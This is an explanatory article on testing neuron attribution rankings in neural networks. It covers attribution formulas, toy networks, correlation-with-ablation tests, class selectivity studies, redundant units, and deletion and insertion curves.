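# How neuron attribution rankings are tested: ablation curves, retraining and planted ground truth

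## What a neuron attribution ranking is and why it needs testing

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a class label or a next word, by passing numbers through many internal units called neurons. Neuron attribution gives each neuron a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. Sorting the neurons by score, most important first, produces a ranking. Researchers use rankings to decide which parts of a network to inspect, edit or remove. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons responsible for single facts in the language model BERT. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, looked for the neurons responsible for passages that a model had memorised, partly because a developer might want to remove private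 data from a model.

There are many ways to compute the score, and they rank the same units differently. Dai and colleagues tried two on BERT, selecting an average of 4.13 neurons per fact with a gradient-based score and 3.96 with activation size. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital city and a place of birth, shared an average of only 0.09 neurons under the gradient-based score but 1.92, nearly half of a typical list, under activation size. Researchers have built tests for the rankings themselves because of disagreements like this one.

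### Units, gradients, baselines and ablation

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. The result for a particular network input is the neuron's activation. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In image networks, a convolution filter applies the same weights at every position of the image, so one filter produces a grid of neurons, called a channel. Researchers usually give the channel one score. "Unit" means either a single neuron or a channel.

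In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the neurons sit in feed-forward blocks called MLPs. Each MLP expands its input into thousands of hidden activations and then projects them back down. Chang and colleagues write the block's output as a sum, $\sum_i h_i v_i$, where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is a fixed vector of weights. The activation sets how much of that vector the block adds to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read. The version of BERT that Dai and colleagues studied has 12 blocks of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, count the same neuron at two word positions as two units, which multiplies the number of units by the number of positions.

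Researchers have long disputed whether it makes sense to score single neurons, because many neurons respond to inputs that look unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) proposed, as a working hypothesis, that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main role, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The list of relevant neurons can still be long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that leaving a model's predictions almost unchanged required keeping about 14,000 neurons per token (a word or piece of a word) in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 286,000 in the largest.

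A ranking is meant to show which units a particular output depended on, so the output has to be specified first. It may be a network's score for "cat", the log-probability of a memorised sentence, or a contrast between two scores. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) uses the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", and Arora and colleagues use the model's preference for "are" over "is" after a plural subject. A contrast can depend on different units from either score alone. For example, a wheel detector raises both car scores equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The ranking also depends on the inputs used. A ranking for one photograph explains one decision, while an average over all photographs of a class describes what the network generally relies on for that class.

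Most scores rely on a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one activation changes very slightly. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every unit. Many scores also need a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of whatever the researcher wants to explain. It may be a black image, or a sentence that differs in one respect ("The parent" in place of "The parents"). Running the baseline through the network gives every unit a reference activation, and the scores then account for the difference between the network's outputs on the real input and on the baseline.

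Ablation means replacing a unit's activation with another value and recomputing everything downstream. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a dataset, and counterfactual ablation sets it to the unit's activation on a contrasting input. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) ablate a channel by setting its bias term to minus infinity, so that the ReLU always outputs zero. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) clamp each neuron to its activation on a black image.

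### How each score works

In the formulas below, $F$ is the chosen output, $x$ the real input and $x'$ the baseline. The activation of the unit being scored is $y$ on the real input and $y'$ on the baseline. A positive score means the unit raised the output.

The simplest score is the activation $y$ itself, which ranks the most active unit first. Chang and colleagues refine it for transformers by multiplying the absolute activation by the length of the neuron's output vector, $|h_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$, and averaging over the tokens of the passage. Computing the score takes one forward pass, but the calculation doesn't use the output under study. Leino and colleagues point out that a unit can be highly active on an input without contributing to the prediction. In a ReLU network, activations are never negative, so the score cannot distinguish units that raise the output from units that lower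 it.

Gradient × activation brings the output in:

$$(y-y')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}$$

This is a straight-line forecast. It takes the slope of the output at the real input and assumes that the slope would stay the same all the way back to the reference activation. With $y'=0$ the formula reduces to gradient times activation in the literal sense. With a contrasting input as the reference, interpretability researchers call it attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, give its cost as two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are. (They subtract the activations in the opposite order, which flips every sign.)

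Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues introduced, is an average gradient. Their definition allows an average over any set of inputs: one image, all images of cats, or a whole dataset. In comparisons with other scores, researchers usually average along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\bigg|_{x'+\alpha(x-x')}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Averaging along the path includes slopes that have disappeared by the endpoint. However, the formula does not contain the activation, so a unit whose activation barely changes can score as high as one whose activation changes a lot.

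Conductance repairs that omission. Dhamdhere and colleagues began from integrated gradients, an older method for scoring inputs such as pixels, which multiplies the change in each input by the average gradient along the same straight line. By the chain rule, the gradient for an input is a sum of terms, one for each hidden unit through which the input acts on the output. Conductance keeps only the terms that pass through the chosen unit and adds them up over all inputs:

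$$\mathrm{Cond}(y)=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As written this is awkward to compute, because it needs the derivative of every unit with respect to every input. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the sum over inputs disappears. On the straight line, $x_i(\alpha)=x_i'+\alpha(x_i-x_i')$, so the factor $x_i-x_i'$ is just $dx_i/d\alpha$. Moving the sum inside the integral gives

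$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right)d\alpha=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

since the bracket is the chain rule for $dy/d\alpha$. The right-hand side is path-integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer. The path is the one that the layer's activations trace while the input moves from baseline to real value, and it need not be straight. In practice one takes $n$ steps along the line, multiplies the gradient at each step by the amount the unit's activation has just changed, and adds the products. Internal influence uses the same gradients but gives every step equal weight.

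The rewritten formula also shows that conductance satisfies completeness, meaning that the conductances of a layer's units add up exactly to the change in output. Summing $\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\frac{dy}{d\alpha}$ over all units of the layer gives $dF/d\alpha$, and integrating that gives $F(x)-F(x')$. This holds only if the whole signal passes through the layer, so it does not hold for the MLP neurons of one transformer block, because the residual stream bypasses them.

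The leave-one-out effect drops gradients and carries out the ablation:

$$F(x)-F(x;\,y\leftarrow r)$$

where $r$ is the replacement value. Chang and colleagues use a version with zero ablation and the loss on a memorised passage, under the name Zero-Out; with a contrasting input as the source of $r$, the procedure is activation patching. It is the exact quantity that gradient × activation approximates. The price is one forward pass per unit, which for BERT means 36,864 passes for a single prompt.

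Dai and colleagues apply integrated gradients to a single neuron, raising its activation from zero to its real value while the rest of the layer stays fixed. Integrating the slope along one variable gives the difference in output between the endpoints, so their score, computed exactly, equals the leave-one-out effect under zero ablation. Chang and colleagues also test a method called integrated gradients, but they scale the whole layer up from zero together, so each neuron's score also depends on the other neurons' activations along the way. Results for "integrated gradients on neurons" in two papers can therefore refer to different scores.

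DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced, replaces the slope at a point with the average slope between the reference and the real value. For a nonlinear function $f$ with input $z$ and reference input $z'$, its Rescale rule uses

$$m=\frac{f(z)-f(z')}{z-z'}$$

and chains these multipliers backwards through the network in the way that ordinary backpropagation chains derivatives. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the procedure is backpropagation with this one substitution. A unit's score is its multiplier times $y-y'$, and the scores again add up to the change in output. One backward pass is enough, so DeepLIFT is much cheaper than a path integral. Its weakness is that the scores depend on how the network is wired: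 two networks that compute the same function can receive different ones. The Rescale rule can also be lopsided. If a network computes the smaller of two numbers by way of a ReLU, the rule gives all the credit to the smaller number and none to the larger, though both matter to a minimum. A further rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately to deal with such cases.

RelP (relevance patching) adapts an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, to transformers. It has the same form as gradient × activation, but it takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the network, in which each nonlinear operation is linear around the current input. The forward pass is unchanged. A normalisation layer divides its input by a measure of the input's size, and RelP treats that divisor as a constant. It also holds constant the attention weights, which mix information from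 different word positions, and the factor between 0 and 1 by which the activation function SiLU multiplies its input. The SiLU factor equals the function's average slope between zero and the current input, so at that step RelP coincides with DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero reference. Where two branches of the network multiply each other, each receives half the gradient so that the product is not counted twice.

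Learned masks turn scoring into a small training problem. The researcher freezes the network, multiplies each activation by an adjustable weight $m_i$, and trains the weights to keep the behaviour intact while making them as small as possible:

$$\min_m\; \ell(x;\,m)+\lambda\sum_i |m_i|$$

The first term is the loss on the behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the pressure towards a sparse mask. After training, $m_i$ is the score. Chang and colleagues adapted two versions from network pruning. Slimming follows the formula directly and tends to leave most weights between 0 and 1, although in use a unit is either present or absent. Hard Concrete draws each weight from a random distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so its weights are closer to those two states. Unlike the other scores, a unit's mask weight depends on which other units the mask has kept. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya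 and colleagues (2026) sort attribution methods into interventions, gradients and masks, and conclude that none is best for every purpose.

### Three networks with one hidden unit

Dhamdhere and colleagues built three toy cases to show how far the scores can diverge. Each network has a single hidden unit, and the whole change in output from the baseline ($x=0$) to the real input goes through that unit, so the correct total is equal to that change.

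In the saturation example, the unit computes $y=2x$ and the output is $\min(y,1)$. At $x=1$, the unit's activation is 2 and the output is 1. The output stopped rising halfway along the path, when $y$ reached 1, so the gradient at the real input is zero and gradient × activation gives the network's only unit a score of 0. Conductance adds up the output's change along the whole path. The output rises with a slope of 1 as $y$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards, so the unit's conductance is 1.

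The overshoot example has a threshold instead of a ceiling. The unit computes $y=x$ and the output is $\max(y-1,0)$, so an input of $1+\varepsilon$, just past the threshold, gives an output of $\varepsilon$. The gradient there is 1, so gradient × activation is $1+\varepsilon$, which is eleven times the true change when $\varepsilon=0.1$. Conductance counts only the change above the threshold and gives $\varepsilon$. In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues use the same example with the threshold at 10 and point out that an infinitesimal step across it makes gradient × input jump from 0 to 10.

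In the wrong-sign example, the unit computes $y=-x$ and the output is $y$, so at $x=1$ the output is −1. The gradient of the output with respect to the unit is +1 everywhere, so internal influence is +1, even though the unit lowered the output. Conductance multiplies that gradient by the change in the unit's value, from 0 to −1, which gives −1.

The printed paper has $\max(y,1)$ in the saturation example and an input of $1-\varepsilon$ in the overshoot example. Both are slips, since neither produces the effect the text describes. The table uses the corrected versions, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and zero as both the reference and the replacement value. The entries that Dhamdhere and colleagues do not work out follow from the formulas by arithmetic.

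| Score | Saturation | Overshoot | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Activation size | 2 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.09 | +1 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues admit that these examples are caricatures, but report that wrong signs also occur in a real sentiment-analysis network. The examples are better at exposing faults than at identifying the best method. Conductance, DeepLIFT and the leave-one-out effect all match the change in output in all three columns, as they must when there is a single unit and a shared reference.

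### Why an ordinary network has no answer key

Attribution methods can disagree even when there are only two units. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper describes a network whose output is the sum of two signals, capped at 1. Suppose both signals are units with activation 1. Ablating either one leaves the output at 1, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but ablating both reduces the output to 0. Gradient × activation is also zero for each, because the sum is above the cap. Conductance gives each unit one half. A learned mask may give them one half each, or 1 and 0, because any two weights that add up to 1 preserve the output and incur the same penalty. Which pair it learns depends on chance details of training.

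These numbers are all correct answers to different questions. Zero is the effect on the output if one unit fails, and one half is a unit's share when credit for the output is divided among the units that produced it. "Which units did this output depend on?" is ambiguous when units can stand in for one another, and part of the disagreement between rankings comes from that ambiguity rather than from bad approximation.

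The other part is harder to isolate, because nobody decided what each unit in an ordinary trained network should do, and training left no record of which units matter for which output. Dhamdhere and colleagues call it "notoriously hard to distinguish strange model behavior from a bad feature importance technique". One channel they examined in an image classifier responds to glare. If a ranking puts such a channel at the top for a photograph of a boat, the classifier may rely on glare on the water, or the score may be faulty, and the ranking alone cannot show which. A sensible-looking ranking doesn't prove much either, since a network may not use the features that a person would. Chang and colleagues face the same problem with memorised text, because the model can recite the passage but the true location of the memory is unknown.

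Researchers have responded in three ways. The most common is ablation, which means switching off the top-ranked units and checking whether the output changes more than it does after switching off lower-ranked units. This works on any trained network without retraining. But the ablated network runs on combinations of activations that may never have occurred in training. Ablating units one at a time is also close to taking a gradient, so, as Dhamdhere and colleagues concede, it artificially favours the gradient × activation score.

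A researcher can also remove the chosen units, or keep only those units, and retrain the remaining weights before measuring performance. If performance is still lower after retraining, the drop is not just the immediate effect of removing units. However, retraining changes the network, which may have learned to do the task in another way.

The remaining option is to train new information into neurons chosen in advance. Chang and colleagues took sentences about things that became widely known only in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models whose training data predated them. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP weight vectors and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. Each weight vector belongs to one neuron, so they knew which neurons held the new information and could count how many of them a ranking recovered. However,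 ordinary training may not store information in randomly scattered neurons as this experiment did.

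## Comparing scores with the effect of removing units

In the simplest ablation test, a researcher measures the leave-one-out effect of each unit and calculates how strongly those effects correlate with a method's scores. Pearson's coefficient is 1 if the scores and effects lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient uses the ranks of the scores and effects instead of their values, so only their order matters.

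Engineers who shrink networks were already using this test before researchers applied it to explanations. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, wanted to delete channels from image classifiers with as little harm as possible. They removed each of the 4,224 channels of a network called VGG-16 in turn, recorded the change in the loss (the error that training minimises) and called the resulting ranking the oracle. Computing an oracle after every deletion would be far too slow, so they derived a cheap substitute from a Taylor expansion. If $C(y)$ is the loss when a unit has activation $y$, then

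$$C(0)=C(y)-y\,C'(y)+\tfrac{1}{2}y^2\,C''(\xi)$$

for some $\xi$ between 0 and $y$. Dropping the last term, which accounts for curvature, leaves a predicted change of $|y\,C'(y)|$. This is gradient × activation without its sign.

In a VGG-16 adapted to recognise bird species, Spearman's correlation with the oracle within a layer averaged 0.73 for gradient × activation, 0.56 for mean activation and 0.27 for the size of a channel's weights. Gradient × activation ranged from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth, and its lead over the other scores also depended on the network. In AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the correlations were 0.58 for gradient × activation, 0.57 for weight size and 0.09 for mean activation.

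### The two ablation tests of conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues used the same idea to compare conductance with three other scores. They worked mainly with Inception, an image classifier, and examined 5,484 of its filters. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they found the ten filters with the highest conductance, ablated them one by one and recorded the drop in the score for the predicted label. They then did the same with the top ten filters from each of the other methods. They also compared the methods on 100 sentences, using a network with 256 convolution filters that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the average Pearson correlations.

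| Score | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The negative value for internal influence shows that the problem in the wrong-sign example also occurs in a real network. Internal influence leaves out the change in the input, which tends to reverse the sign here because the sentiment network's input is word vectors with mostly negative entries. Activation also does badly because filters can push the verdict in either direction, and activation doesn't distinguish between the two.

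Gradient × activation came first on both networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues do not conclude that it is the best score, because ablating units one at a time is so close to taking a gradient. Conductance follows a path along which all the units change together, so it can differ from the leave-one-out effect even when calculated exactly. A correlation of 0.92 is useful for estimating leave-one-out effects with little compute, but it doesn't establish that they are the right measure of importance. The test did separate internal influence and activation from the two better scores, which is all Dhamdhere and colleagues expected it to do.

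They do not discuss a further problem. Each method supplied its own ten filters, so the four correlations for the image network are based on four different sets of filters. A method could pick ten filters that hardly matter and still have a correlation of 1 if its scores were proportional to their tiny effects. An important filter that a method wrongly ranked eleventh or lower would not be included in its correlation.

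The choice of items can also change the correlation coefficient. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applied the test to the tokens a language model reads and writes, rather than to its neurons. The correlation was lower when the calculation included every token, probably because most tokens had low scores and noise dominated their effects. Taking only the top ten avoids that noise, but it also narrows the range of scores, which can lower a correlation. The 0.92 from ten filters is therefore not comparable with the 0.73 that Molchanov and colleagues obtained from whole layers. Researchers still select items this way. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports average Spearman correlations of 0.945 and 0.952 for two language models, from ablating the ten internal features with the largest estimated effects on each task.

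In their second test, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of their conductance for an image, highest first, until the network changed its prediction. This took 3.7 filters on average. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they instead removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for just 5 of the 100 images. Ten filters are less than 0.2% of those they examined, so conductance identified a very small group on which the prediction depended, and internal influence usually did not. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because it tests whether the selected filters affect the prediction at all. However, they report no such figure for gradient × activation, the one method that beat conductance in the first test, or for filters chosen at random.

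Dhamdhere and colleagues left both ablation tests out of the main text of the paper's published 2019 version. There, they based their case for conductance on axioms and on training small classifiers that use only the selected filters.

### Predicting the effect of removing a group

Shrikumar and colleagues modified the test to remove many neurons at once. They used a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and examined its two convolutional layers separately. In each layer, they picked the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and set them all to those values. They then compared the actual change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. A method's error was the absolute difference between the two, averaged over images.

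In the second layer, DeepLIFT's error was 145.7 with its default settings and 255.1 with the Rescale rule throughout. The error was 255.3 for gradient × activation and 255.5 for conductance computed in ten steps. The only difference between the two DeepLIFT versions is that the default applies RevealCancel to the fully connected layers, so that rule accounts for the improvement. In the first layer the gap was much smaller, with an error of 422.2 for default DeepLIFT and 454 to 459 for the other three. DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds, while ten-step conductance took 564.

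These errors measure calibration, meaning whether the scores have the right total size, and reveal little about ranking. Suppose that ablating two neurons together lowers the output by 3. Scores of 1 and 2 give an error of zero, and so do the same scores in reverse order. Scores of 10 and 20 rank the neurons the same way as 1 and 2 but give an error of 27. The methods also didn't choose the neurons in this test, which had already been selected by activation differences.

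The test adds a check on scores for groups of units. Completeness guarantees that DeepLIFT and conductance scores add up correctly for a whole layer, but not for a tenth of it. Shrikumar and colleagues do not recommend gradient × activation in most cases, despite its near-tie with conductance, because saturation can still make its scores misleading.

### Class selectivity, and why layers should be kept apart

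The ablation test can also check beliefs about which neurons matter. Many researchers had concentrated on neurons that respond to a single class of input, on the assumption that the network depends on them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, put the assumption to the test. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

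where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average on all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that is active for one class only. Like activation size, it ignores everything that happens downstream of the unit.

They set each unit to zero and recorded the change in the network's test loss. In a small network trained on MNIST, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and this change was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Results were similar for mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class.

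Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring accuracy on individual classes as well as overall. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%. Zhou and colleagues therefore call selectivity a good predictor of a unit's importance to individual classes. But two of the original team, Barrett and Morcos, in a 2018 review with Macke, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the size of the correlation between selectivity and this importance at about 0.22 and noted that many highly selective units were unimportant. A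 correlation that weak is not enough to choose units by, but the bed unit shows that overall accuracy is the wrong output for judging a unit that matters mainly to a few classes.

In another reply, *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) compared ranking all of a network's neurons together with ranking each layer separately. They ranked neurons by mutual information and by their own selectivity measure, then removed them cumulatively from the top or bottom of each ranking. They averaged results over 50 networks for MNIST and for a similar set of clothing images, and over 35 for CIFAR-10. When they ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together, removing those with the least information about the class did more harm than removing neurons at random, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked each layer separately,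 removing the informative neurons generally did more harm than random removal, and removing the uninformative ones did less.

Their explanation is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds inside every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Neurons in the first layer detect general features, so each carries little information about the class, but the later layers depend on them. Neurons in deeper layers carry more information about the class, but many duplicate one another. Ranking all the layers together therefore puts first-layer neurons at the bottom, and removing them destroys the features that the rest of the network relies on.

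This resolves only part of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues had already analysed the layers of their CIFAR-10 network separately and found no positive correlation in the later ones. That network also used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in their own networks with batch normalisation, and their clear results come from fully connected networks with ReLU units.

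Attribution scores are also hard to compare across layers. For the bird network, Molchanov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 for gradient × activation within layers, but only 0.14 when they pooled the raw scores of all layers. One reason may be that their score averages over the positions in a channel, whereas ablation removes the whole channel, and layers differ greatly in the number of positions. Dividing each layer's scores by the square root of their summed squares brought the pooled correlation back to 0.73. However, this rescaling gives every layer the same overall size of score, even if the network depends on some layers much more than on others.

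### Units that can replace each other

Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively because most networks have more neurons than they need, and ablating a single one often has a negligible effect. In the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, classification failed only after they removed about the 250 highest-ranked of 500 neurons, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that studies of selectivity may have reached conflicting conclusions because they relied on single ablations.

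Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such redundancy directly in a digit classifier with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 44.5 percentage points, depending on the unit. They then removed units in pairs and found that this sometimes did more damage than the two separate removals added together. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the images of the digit 6 when either unit was missing, but failed on those images when both were missing.

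A toy network with four units places a redundant pair, like the one in the capped-sum example, alongside two other units:

$$f=\max(u_1,u_2)+0.5\,u_3+0\cdot u_4$$

All four activations are 1, so the output is 1.5. The first two units are backups for each other, the third makes a smaller contribution of its own, and the fourth does nothing. Ablation to zero gives these leave-one-out effects:

| Ablated unit | Remaining output | Leave-one-out effect |
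|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1.5 | 0 |
| $u_2$ | 1.5 | 0 |
| $u_3$ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $u_4$ | 1.5 | 0 |

Removing $u_1$ and $u_2$ together lowers the output by 1, twice the effect of removing $u_3$. But when either is removed alone, it looks as useless as $u_4$. Computing every leave-one-out effect exactly does not solve this problem, and Chang and colleagues found that exhaustive leave-one-out scoring was weak at locating memorised text. In large models, the effect of removing one neuron can also be too small to measure reliably.

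The toy network also shows that the correlation test can penalize a method for crediting both units in the redundant pair. A method that divides the credit for the maximum equally between them would give scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These add up to the full output of 1.5, and only the idle unit gets nothing, but their Pearson correlation with the leave-one-out effects is just 0.33. A method that gave 0, 0, 0.5 and 0 would get a perfect correlation of 1, although its scores would not distinguish the two backups from the idle unit.

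## Deletion and insertion curves over units

Leave-one-out effects miss units that can replace each other, so researchers also ablate units in groups and use the ranking to choose the groups. For a deletion curve, they ablate more and more units from the top of the ranking down and plot the output at each stage. For an insertion curve, they start with every unit ablated and restore units in the same order. With a good ranking, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

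### Building the two curves

Both curves follow the same procedure:

1. Rank the units. If the scores have signs, sort them either by value, which puts units that lower the output at the bottom, or by absolute value, which mixes those units with the ones that raise it.
2. Choose the group sizes $k$ at which to measure. In a small network, this can be every number from zero to the total. In a large one, it is usually a grid of about ten sizes.
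3. For deletion, ablate the top $k$ units. For insertion, ablate everything except the top $k$.
4. Run the network on a set of inputs and record the chosen output.
5. Rescale the output so that the intact network scores 1 and the fully ablated network scores 0.
6. Calculate the area under the curve, usually with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines. A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

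Let $m(S)$ be the output when only the units in $S$ are intact, $N$ the set of all units and $T_k$ the top $k$. The heights of the deletion and insertion curves at size $k$ are then

$$D(k)=\frac{m(N\setminus T_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad I(k)=\frac{m(T_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Researchers who evaluate explanations of text classifiers call the corresponding properties comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A set of units is comprehensive if the behaviour disappears without it, so comprehensiveness at size $k$ is $1-D(k)$. A set is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone, so $1-I(k)$ measures how far the top $k$ units fall short of sufficiency.

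Ablating units from the bottom of the ranking up gives the insertion curve in reverse. With 100 units, ablating the lowest 70 is the same as keeping the top 30. Many older experiments removed the "least important" units first, so their results are also insertion curves.

Measuring a curve at ten sizes takes only ten forward passes per input, whereas leave-one-out scoring takes one for every unit. The area under a curve depends on the order of the units but not on the magnitude of their scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. It also depends on the replacement value, as every ablation test does.

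### The toy network again

Both curves can be computed by hand for the four-unit network from the correlation test, $f=\max(u_1,u_2)+0.5\,u_3+0\cdot u_4$. All activations are 1, the intact output is 1.5, and ablation sets a unit to zero. The table compares an order that keeps the two backups, $u_1$ and $u_2$, together with one that puts $u_3$ between them. Each entry is the output divided by 1.5 after ablating (deletion) or restoring (insertion) the given number of units.

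| Order | Curve | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1,u_2,u_3,u_4$ | Deletion | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.458 |
| $u_1,u_2,u_3,u_4$ | Insertion | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 0.708 |
| $u_1,u_3,u_2,u_4$ | Deletion | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0.542 |
| $u_1,u_3,u_2,u_4$ | Insertion | 0 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.792 |

Each step covers a quarter of the units. The trapezoid rule gives the two end points half weight, so the first area is $\tfrac14(0.5+1+0.333+0+0)=0.458$.

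Separating the backups in the ranking improves the insertion area but worsens the deletion area. Removing only one backup does not lower the output, so the deletion area is lower when they are removed one after the other. For insertion, one backup is enough, and restoring the other next uses a step that could have restored $u_3$. None of the 24 possible orders achieves both the lowest deletion area, 0.458, and the highest insertion area, 0.792. When units are redundant, an order that improves one area can therefore worsen the other.

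Random orders average 0.639 on both curves, so both orders in the table beat chance on each. Ranking by leave-one-out effects may not, because it puts $u_3$ first and leaves the other three units tied at zero. If the tie breaks as $u_3,u_1,u_2,u_4$, the deletion area is 0.458 and the insertion area is 0.708. If it breaks as $u_3,u_4,u_1,u_2$, the areas are 0.625 and 0.542, and the insertion area is worse than chance. The equal-credit scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 can produce either order in the table, depending on how ties break, but they always put the idle unit last.

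### Early curves in small, translation and vision networks

The idea came from tests of heatmaps, which score the pixels of an image. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes replacing image regions in order of relevance, from most to least and then from least to most, and measuring the area between the two curves. For units, that area equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. It is 0.25 for both unit orders in the toy network, so the combined number does not distinguish them. The paper also treats the area as a joint measure of the heatmap method, the classifier's scoring function and the way of replacing regions, so a large area is not evidence about the heatmap method alone.

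Amjad and colleagues trace curves of this kind by removing neurons cumulatively. In the third hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 disabled the classifier, while removing all the others had a negligible effect, so the two directions of removal agreed. In the redundant last hidden layer, a deletion curve would stay high through many removals even with a good ranking, because the spare neurons compensate for the removed ones.

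Amjad and colleagues also found that, in the second hidden layer of their network for clothing images, removing the neurons with the highest class selectivity did more harm than removing neurons at random, and so did removing those with the lowest. A good ranking should produce the first result but not the second. One possible reason for the second, which they illustrate with a hypothetical case, is that their selectivity measure counts only the class that a neuron distinguishes best. If one class is especially easy to recognise, neurons for that class may fill the top of the ranking, while neurons that separate the other classes end up at the bottom.

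Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, applied the test to translation networks. They trained several networks on the same task and ranked the neurons in one by how closely each matched its best counterpart in another, assuming that independently trained networks would all learn the important features. Setting the 50 highest-ranked neurons (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Doing the same to the 50 lowest-ranked neurons lowered it by only 0.5 points.

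Comparing the top of a ranking with the bottom is an easier test than comparing the top with a random selection. If a network has idle neurons, any ranking that puts them last will produce a wide gap between top and bottom, even if the rest of its order is arbitrary. Dalvi and colleagues' comparison with other rankings is more informative. Ablating neurons in order of their activation variance, or of their distance from the mean, did less damage than following the cross-network ranking.

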